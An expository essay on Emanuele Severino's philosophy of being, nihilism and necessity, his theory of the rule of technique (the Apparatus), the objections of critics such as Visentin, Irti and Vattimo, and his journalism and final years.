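On this reading, believers and atheists both believe in becoming, the idea that things come out of nothing and return to it. Metaphysicians and Christians posited an eternal God to explain how this could happen and to protect people from the threat of returning to nothing. But if an eternal being already contains or governs everything, nothing really new can happen. Modern philosophers who took becoming seriously therefore had to reject God and every other unchanging order. In the introduction to Toniolo and Testoni's *Cristianesimo e Emanuele Severino* (2021), Ines Testoni recalls that Severino made this point to a commission on Italian schooling that the education minister Luigi Berlinguer set up in 1997. He told its members that contemporary thought can refute religious tradition because both rest on a belief in becoming, and if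 one thing can come from nothing, everything can, without God's intervention.

Severino admired the thinkers who drew this conclusion most rigorously, above all Leopardi, Nietzsche and Gentile. He compared his work on them to a laboratory scientist's, who lets a virus grow to its full strength to learn what it can do. Friends told him that he had invented the Nietzsche he described. He doubted it, but replied that if the historical Nietzsche was different, so much the worse for Nietzsche, since only the version in his books could overthrow the tradition.

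The reply is disarming, but it exposes a weakness. Severino is reconstructing what philosophers ought to have said if they believed in becoming and were consistent, which does not establish what moved actual societies. Perissinotto raised this difficulty in his preface to Spanio's volume. He doubted both that the West has a single history and that one unconscious belief drives it. He argued that the scheme benefits from simplicity as an interpretative model, but that anyone who takes the model for the logic of events has oversimplified them.

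The word "nihilism" had a different sense in Nietzsche and in Heidegger. For Nietzsche it named the condition in which the highest values lose their force and life no longer seems to have an aim. He wanted people to overcome it by affirming a world of becoming without God or any "true world" behind it. Severino regarded this affirmation as nihilism at its most consistent, because it implies that every being comes from nothing and returns to nothing.

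Heidegger blamed metaphysics for attending to beings and forgetting being itself, which the earliest Greeks had glimpsed as presence, the open field in which things can show themselves. In the opening pages of the book, Severino objects that being and presence are connected in early Greek thought but are not the same. He argues that the tradition, including Heidegger, forgot the plain opposition between being and nothing. Nihilism in Severino's sense was therefore already complete in Plato, rather than beginning with modern unbelief or any loss of meaning, and it includes contented medieval Christians as much as despairing nineteenth-century novelists.

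It also follows that nihilism has never destroyed anything. People believe that things become nothing and act on that belief, but things do not become nothing. In a passage of the "Risposta alla Chiesa" that Cabella takes as his starting point, Severino calls nihilism the celebration of "the penury of existence". People suppose that existence is scarce, so that the present can exist only if the past and the future do not.

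### *Destino della necessità*

In 1980 the publisher Adelphi opened its philosophical series with Severino's *Destino della necessità*. In it, he settled a question he had previously left open, which was whether beings, if they are all eternal and merely come into view, could have come into view differently or not at all.

He answered that they could not. A thing's coming into view is also something, so it too is a being and is eternal. If a woman accepts a job and we say that she could have refused it, then according to Severino we are saying that her acceptance, which is something, could have been nothing. But no being can be nothing, so her acceptance could never have been nothing. Every event is therefore necessary, including every decision. Free will, understood as the power to have chosen otherwise, belongs to the nihilistic error. Experience does not reveal such a power either, because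 we see the woman hesitate and then accept, but we never see the refusal she supposedly could have given.

This differs from the familiar determinism in which past causes and laws of nature produce the decision, because Severino denies that anything can produce anything. Producing something would mean bringing it out of nothing. Critics can answer the step from eternity to necessity with the same reply they make to the eternity thesis. "She might not have accepted" can mean that there might have been no such acceptance, which does not require an acceptance that is nothing. A reader who thought this kind of paraphrase adequate for the flame that has gone out will think it adequate here.

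Severino's position had changed greatly since the *Studi di filosofia della prassi* (1962), which looked to human practice for a way to free truth from the contradiction of appearing incompletely. Galimberti, then a student in Basel, summarized this thesis in German for the philosopher Karl Jaspers when he gave him the book. Practice included the choice of Christian faith, which might turn out to be the right one. After 1980, Severino's philosophy left no such choice to make. Christianity claims that God was free not to create the world and that people sin freely, and both claims are false if every event is necessary. Severino also came to treat faith itself as an error, because a believer takes as certain something that does not show itself. Tomatis notes that he found this contradiction in the New Testament's own definition of faith as a proof of things that do not appear. He therefore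 no longer considered Christianity a "problem", his earlier term for a claim that might complete the truth, and saw it as another form of nihilism.

Severino thought that asking what to do to escape nihilism was itself nihilistic, because it treats escape as something to produce. He kept the words "freedom" and "responsibility" but tried to redefine them. Perissinotto wondered whether the new definitions still relate to the circumstances in which people needed those words. For example, telling a judge that an accident is eternal does not help the judge decide whether the driver could have braked.

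### The three sequels

Severino continued the argument in three long books that depend on two terms, "earth" and "isolation". The earth is everything that comes into view in a life, including people, landscapes, pains and plans. It is isolated when people take it for all there is and lose sight of the truth against which it appears. This isolation is the condition of mortals, who believe that they will become nothing.

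- *La Gloria* (2001) takes up whether the isolation will last for ever, a point left undecided in 1980. Severino subtitled the book a "resolution" of *Destino della necessità* and answered that the isolation must end, because no arrival can be the last. A thing that came into view and could never give way to anything further would have to belong to the permanent background of all appearing. But that background was already there before the thing arrived, and would then have been without a part of itself. "Glory" is his name for the endless arrival of beings.
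- *Oltrepassare* (2007), or "Going Beyond", concerns how anything can overcome error and pain if they too are eternal. For Severino, overcoming does not erase them. They remain exactly what they are, but they appear together with the truth that goes beyond them, and so no longer as the whole of what there is.
- *La morte e la terra* (2011) is about what happens to someone who dies. Severino answers that death completes that person's isolated life, and that what follows is the "earth that saves", the same earth no longer cut off from the truth.

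Severino wrote the last of these after his wife Esterina died in 2009, and dedicated it to her. Galimberti, who had lost his own wife Tatjana the year before, reports that Severino told him the two women were in "Joy" and that "we are the ones who are unwell". Joy is Severino's technical term for the appearing of the whole, in which every contradiction is already resolved. Galimberti adds that the earth that saves is not paradise. As Cabella insists, Severino did not deny that people die, only that dying turns them into nothing.

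The consolation is limited, because if every moment is eternal, so is every moment of agony. *Oltrepassare* places that agony in a wider setting but offers no release from its having happened. The claims about what follows death also rest wholly on deduction. Severino had conceded in the 1960s that experience does not show what happens to things once they have left view, and nothing in the later books changes that.

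### Visentin's objection

Natoli once compared Severino's philosophy to the cinema as the two walked through Campo Santa Margherita in Venice. Each frame is still, but the frames come and go on the screen in apparent motion. Severino liked the image enough to use it in the *Corriere della Sera*. Natoli observed, however, that the frames do come and go, which revives Bontadini's old objection that becoming, which Severino had rejected, returns in his philosophy.

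Mauro Visentin's contribution to Spanio's volume is the most careful statement of this worry. He concedes more than most critics, agreeing that a passage from being to nothing is self-contradictory and that nobody can really think it. But he rejects Severino's replacement for it, the appearing and disappearing of eternal things.

Severino holds that a flash of lightning appears because it has entered the "circle of appearing", the single lasting field in which things come into view. We see the flash because of its tie to that field. The tie is itself a being, so it is eternal and still exists when the flash has gone. Visentin asks why, in that case, the flash disappears. Severino would presumably reply that the tie has also dropped out of view while continuing to exist. But he had answered the regress of appearings by claiming that an appearing always includes its own appearing. An appearing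 that no longer appears has therefore lost what makes it an appearing and should have ceased to exist, which the whole theory was meant to rule out. Severino can add that the flash continues to appear in the infinite appearing of the whole. Visentin answers that this would be another kind of appearing and does not explain the loss of the first.

Vincenzo Vitiello made a similar point with a simpler argument. If the whole first contains a bright sky and then also a dark one, it has changed. If it has always contained both, as Severino holds, everything is present and nothing ever arrives or leaves.

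In *Tautótēs* (1995), Severino held that the arriving and the leaving are also eternal and so add nothing to the whole. Vitiello's dilemma starts from this answer. At the conference, Severino replied by appealing to the foundation of his philosophy, the originary structure. A mathematician who starts from unproved postulates may later discover that they lead to a contradiction, he said, but the originary structure is undeniable rather than postulated, and nothing that follows from the undeniable can contradict it. Objectors must therefore attack the foundation directly and not "start from halfway". Even then, he argued, they rely on it, because they mean something different from what he says, and the foundation begins with the claim that different things differ.

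This is a good defence of the claim that different things differ. It gives less support to the claim that eternal things come and go, which Severino takes from experience and whose consistency with the rest of his position is the point in dispute. Severino had looked for a hidden false assumption when arguing against Bontadini. Visentin thinks Severino makes one himself by assuming that any account of change, nihilistic or not, can be free of contradiction.

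## Writings on technique, newspaper columns and the years at San Raffaele

If things can come out of nothing and return to it, the greatest power is the ability to make them do so. Severino called this power technique (*tecnica*). From the late 1970s he argued in a series of books that technique, which most people regard as a tool, is destined to rule the world. Much of the argument concerns competition between powers, so readers can assess it without first accepting his claim that every being is eternal.

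### The first books and the Apparatus, 1978–1988

In *Gli abitatori del tempo* ("The Inhabitants of Time", 1978), Severino argued that Christianity, Marxism and technique, though apparent enemies, share the belief that things are temporary. In *Téchne* (1979), subtitled "the roots of violence", he defined technique as the scientifically controlled capacity to produce and destroy things. Caiano (2024), in *Ontologia e tecnica*, stresses the link with the Greek idea of a thing as something that can either be or not be. Such a thing is at the disposal of anyone able to make or unmake it. Severino traced violence to the same idea, because to will anything is to want something to be other than it is. He considered even charity and tolerance hidden forms of violence.

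*La tendenza fondamentale del nostro tempo* ("The Fundamental Tendency of Our Time", 1988) set out his account of the Apparatus. As Magris (2014), in *La questione della tecnica*, explains, this means science and technology together with all the systems they need in order to work. A missile, for example, requires physicists but also factories, budgets and a state that can collect taxes. The argument, which Severino repeated for the rest of his life, runs as follows:

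1. Capitalism, communism, democracy and Christianity have aims that exclude one another. A world organized for profit, for example, is not a Christian world.
2. To prevail, each of these powers relies on the share of the Apparatus it controls.
3. A means wears out with use, and rivals keep improving theirs. Each power must therefore strengthen its share and stop its own values from getting in the way.
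4. When the aim and the strength of the means conflict, a power that puts its aim first loses to one that does not. The survivors put strength first, and the means becomes the end.
5. What an activity is depends on what it is for. A power whose end has changed is no longer the same power, even if it keeps its name.
6. The Apparatus already has an end of its own, the unlimited growth of its capacity to achieve ends. The surviving powers now serve that end, so technique rules them.

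Step 4 is the least secure. A power can put strength first for years for the sake of something else. A democracy at war, for example, may censor newspapers and ration food, then stop both when peace comes. Severino's argument requires a conflict that never ends, and he derived one from the belief in becoming. On that belief, a thing must struggle against what it has been, and against other things, to become something else. This makes the conflict a matter of principle, but the argument then depends on his reading of Western history as nihilism.

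### The Soviet Union

Severino's main example was the Soviet Union. In 1988 he described the United States and the Soviet Union as a "duumvirate" that governed the earth. Their nuclear arsenals prevented either from defeating the other and any third state from displacing them. The outcome of their rivalry therefore depended on which side's aims hampered the Apparatus more. Marxist doctrine required a planned economy and a classless society, even if these reduced efficiency, while the pursuit of profit left the Apparatus much freer. Soviet leaders had to relax the doctrine to keep up, and Severino took the democratization of those years as a sign that they had begun to.

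The Soviet state dissolved three years later. On 11 December 1998 Severino gave a lecture at the Italian embassy in Moscow, which appeared in English as *Technics, Nihilism, Truth* (2011). He said that state socialism had gradually given itself up to save its tool, above all the nuclear arsenal. He added that the arsenal still kept Russia among the privileged countries despite its economic difficulties.

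The 1988 analysis predicted the direction of change well, although Gorbachev's reforms were already under way when Severino wrote it. It fits the aftermath less well, because Russian industry and science shrank in the 1990s, which is hard to explain if the country had exchanged socialism for the growth of the Apparatus. Step 5 also makes the theory difficult to test. If a communist party adopts markets and stays in power, as China's did, Severino could reply that it is no longer communist.

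### Capitalism, networks and politics, 1993–2017

In *Il declino del capitalismo* ("The Decline of Capitalism", 1993) Severino applied the argument to capitalism, which had won the Cold War. Capitalism had restrained the Apparatus less than Marxism had, but still restrained it. *Capitalismo senza futuro* ("Capitalism without a Future", 2012) describes two ways in which capitalism declines. Goods sell only while they are scarce, and technique could make them abundant, so capitalists have to hold it back. Production for profit also damages the earth on which production depends. Capitalists must either destroy the basis of their own profits or use the Apparatus to protect the earth, in which case profit is no longer their governing aim.

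Software illustrates the point about scarcity. A copy costs almost nothing to make, so sellers use licences and digital locks to keep copies scarce. But software also shows that companies can hold technique back for decades and grow rich by doing so. Severino's prediction allows for such delays, since he said in the Moscow lecture that capitalism, democracy and Christianity would each have to give themselves up "in different forms and at different times".

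Severino published *Il destino della tecnica* ("The Destiny of Technique", 1998) between these two books. In it he considered how technique gains recognition. He had argued in 1988 that power exists only where others acknowledge it. On this view, science dominates the world because societies believe that it does, just as earlier societies believed that a magical fire made the sun rise. In the new book he argued that computer networks reach people one at a time, and that an individual resists less than a group. He called the result "electronic democracy". Whatever messages people send, he argued, the network above all communicates its own power, and he took this as the deepest meaning of Marshall McLuhan's phrase "the medium is the message". He also connected technique to his oldest theme, claiming that an unbroken continuity leads from Parmenides' thought of being to modern technique (quoted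 in Bortoluzzi, *Ontologie und Technik*, 2021).

*Il tramonto della politica* ("The Twilight of Politics", 2017) extended the argument to parties and states. Each controls a fraction of the Apparatus and must increase it, so politics comes to serve technique. In an October 2016 interview with Daniela Monti for the *Corriere della Sera*, Severino had called wars and other conflicts between states a rearguard action compared with the conflict between all the traditional powers and technique. He said the United States and Russia already shared the aim of strengthening technique, so a third world war was impossible unless they were blind to this. That exception weakens the prediction considerably, since governments have often gone to war against their own interests. Although people would be a means to the Apparatus's power, he also expected it to make them better off than movements that take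 humanity as their purpose, just as capitalism had done more for people than socialism.

### Why no truth can forbid technique anything

Competition alone would show only that technique is strong. Even a strong tool can be subject to a law that forbids some of its uses, if such a law exists and people can know it. Severino therefore made philosophy essential to his argument.

He had already argued that anyone who takes becoming seriously must reject every unchanging order, including any law of God or of nature that could limit technique. In his view, Leopardi, Nietzsche and Gentile reached this conclusion in different ways. Leopardi was the first to show that beings that come from nothing cannot be saved from returning to it. Nietzsche announced the death of God and of every other absolute. Gentile argued that thought creates reality and so has to overcome anything supposed to exist before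 it. Once these limits are gone, technique is limited only by what it cannot yet do. "Why should man not do what he can actually do?" Severino asked in Moscow.

Few engineers or ministers have read Gentile, but Severino did not think they needed to. He compared modern philosophy to a man who swings a sword without knowing its power. He pointed out that scientists, too, had stopped presenting their laws as absolute truths and now treated them as hypotheses open to revision. But the argument has a gap, because the absence of an eternal law against something does not mean that nothing forbids it. People also forbid things by agreement, knowing that they could have agreed otherwise.

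### Irti's objection

The jurist Natalino Irti debated Severino in Catania on 8 February 2000, and the exchange grew into their book *Dialogo su diritto e tecnica* (2001). Irti did not claim that laws rest on truth. According to Colaiori's *Razionalità della tecnica e irrazionalità della produzione giuridica nel mercato capitalistico dell'informazione* (2022), he wanted them at least to serve some ideological aim, since otherwise efficiency alone would determine them. In a *Corriere* article quoted by the Fondazione Bassetti, he described law and politics as another earthly power, able to confront biology, physics and finance and compete with them for control of the world. He thought nobody could foresee which side would win.

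Severino replied that technique can pursue an unlimited number of ends and keep increasing its power, so it can dominate the other forces, including law. Lawmakers end up adjusting the rules to whatever technique makes possible. Irti himself gave an example from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. At the Nuremberg trials, Admiral Karl Dönitz produced a statement from the American admiral Chester Nimitz showing that the United States had also waged indiscriminate submarine warfare. The court did not base Dönitz's sentence on a breach of the laws of war. Speer concluded that aircraft and better detection had done away with the legal rule.

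Luigi Mengoni, another jurist who joined the debate, answered that politics had reduced the power of technique. Italy, for example, shut its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987. Severino could reply that Italians then bought electricity from neighbours who had kept theirs, so the ban only moved that part of the Apparatus abroad. Neither case settles the dispute, but Irti needs less evidence because he has to show only that the contest is open. Severino has to show that its result is certain, and political history does not establish that.

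The philosopher Gianni Vattimo, who had debated Severino on Italian television in 1986, argued that technique does not advance by itself, because somebody has to decide and invest. In his view, treating it as an impersonal force protects the people who use it for their own ends. Severino could count those people among the competing powers, but he would still have to explain why they can never choose to stop.

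### Why the rule of technique will also end

Severino neither recommended technique nor joined those who called it inhuman. In *Capitalismo senza futuro*, he wrote that people have always understood human beings as forces that organize means to achieve ends (translated in Pitari 2019, *Emanuele Severino on the Meaning of Scientific Specialization*). By this definition, technique is the most consistent form of humanity, so critics who share the definition have no grounds for objecting to technique.

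Even so, he held that its rule would not last. In *Il nulla e la poesia* (1990), a book on Leopardi, he wrote of a coming "paradise of technique", in which the Apparatus would give people everything they had failed to achieve before. In the Moscow lecture he explained that this paradise must fail because its inhabitants would owe their happiness to a science that offers only hypotheses, so they could never be certain that it would last. The more they had, the more they would fear losing it, and their paradise would become the place of their deepest anguish. Truth is the one good that technique cannot provide, so people would have to look for it again. They might return to the old metaphysics or see that no being was ever in danger of becoming nothing.

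This psychological claim is open to doubt, since people cross bridges every day without demanding certainty from engineers. Severino also had a metaphysical reason. He held that the contradiction in nihilism has already been overcome in the eternal whole, and that this overcoming must eventually appear. This reason depends on his thesis that all beings are eternal.

### The newspaper columns

Many Italians who had never read Severino's books knew his name. He had published prose poems in the *Giornale di Brescia* in 1947 (Giornale di Brescia, 2025), but he began writing regularly for newspapers because of the bomb that killed eight people at an anti-fascist demonstration in Piazza della Loggia, Brescia, on 28 May 1974. Four days after the bombing, the new local daily *Bresciaoggi* published his article "I piani del fascismo" ("The Plans of Fascism"). He argued that the bombers wanted to provoke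 the left into a violent reaction that would justify a coup. Paolo Barbieri, whose *Emanuele Severino giornalista* (2025) reconstructs his journalism, finds it astonishing how exactly the article described the plan. Its reputation for having anticipated the trials by forty years is fair as regards the motive, though the courts still had to establish who was guilty. *Bresciaoggi* reports that Severino later included his articles for the paper in *Téchne*. The publisher Morcelliana reprinted "I piani del fascismo" in 2015.

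Severino's column in the *Corriere della Sera* began on 20 July 1979. Tedeschi (2026), in *Severino in redazione*, counts more than 500 articles from then until Severino's death. Two editors, Giulio Nascimbeni and Gaspare Barbiellini Amidei, persuaded him to write for the culture pages, and he contributed most often when Armando Torno ran them. The articles dealt with war, terrorism, abortion, euthanasia and the crises of communism, capitalism and the Church, and Severino placed them among his "so-called writings". L'Antidiplomatico (2025) notes that he habitually interpreted Italian events through international relations, above all the duumvirate.

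In December 2004, while Italians were arguing over a restrictive law on assisted reproduction, Severino published "L'embrione e il paradosso di Aristotele" in the *Corriere*. Defenders of the law often said that an embryo is potentially a human being. Severino replied that, for Aristotle, whatever is potentially something is also potentially not that thing, so potentiality cannot show that the embryo is already human. This argument works only against those who rely on potentiality, not against those who hold that the embryo is actually human from conception. He collected his writings on the subject in *Sull'embrione* (2005).

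*La potenza dell'errare* (2013) discusses Pope Francis's letter to the journalist Eugenio Scalfari. In it, Severino examined Jesus' instruction to give Caesar what is Caesar's and God what is God's, which people often cite in favour of separating Church and state. He argued that Jesus would not let Caesar have anything that was against God, or accept neutral laws that left citizens free to live against God. Severino concluded that the state's laws would have to be Christian, so the Church's peace with democracy could only be temporary. Catholics can answer that the Second Vatican Council defended religious freedom in 1965 on the ground that nobody should be forced to believe. In an interview about the Iraq war, summarized by the Fondazione Bassetti, Severino said that religious fundamentalism would also become subordinate to technique, after seeming to prevail for a time.

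### San Raffaele and the last years

After leaving Ca' Foscari, Severino taught fundamental ontology at the Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan. Massimo Cacciari had set up its philosophy faculty in 2002, and Severino's former pupils Donà and Tagliapietra also taught there. Severino continued to publish demanding theoretical books alongside his journalism. Torno (2013) reported that he had written *Intorno al senso del nulla* in a single burst, though he had been thinking about its subject all his life. In 2013 he also founded the journal *La filosofia futura*. He later published *Dike* (2015), *Storia, Gioia* (2016) and *Testimoniando il destino* (2019).

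In 2017 he met the Dutch physicist Gerard 't Hooft, a Nobel laureate, in Milan to discuss determinism and free will. 't Hooft believes that a fully deterministic process underlies quantum mechanics and that its apparent randomness comes from our ignorance of that process. Like Severino, he therefore denies that events could have gone otherwise. But in 't Hooft's physics, earlier states of the world determine later ones by law, which is the kind of determinism Severino had rejected in *Destino della necessità*. Severino also regarded scientific theories as revisable hypotheses, so agreement from physics could not have confirmed his view. Both men contributed to the volume *Determinism and Free Will* (2019).

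Severino died in Brescia on 17 January 2020, aged ninety. His family announced the death only after the funeral.

His books exist in French, German, Spanish and Catalan, but English translations came late. In 2016, Verso published *The Essence of Nihilism*, edited by Ines Testoni and Alessandro Carrera, and Nicoletta Cusano edited a collection of essays, *Nihilism and Destiny*. According to Pitari, *The Essence of Nihilism* was still his only complete book in English in 2019. *The Originary Structure* followed in 2025. In Brescia, the Casa Severino museum commemorates him, and the Centro Casa Severino, an association for the study of his work, supports research. The city is also hosting study days on his thought in December 2026.
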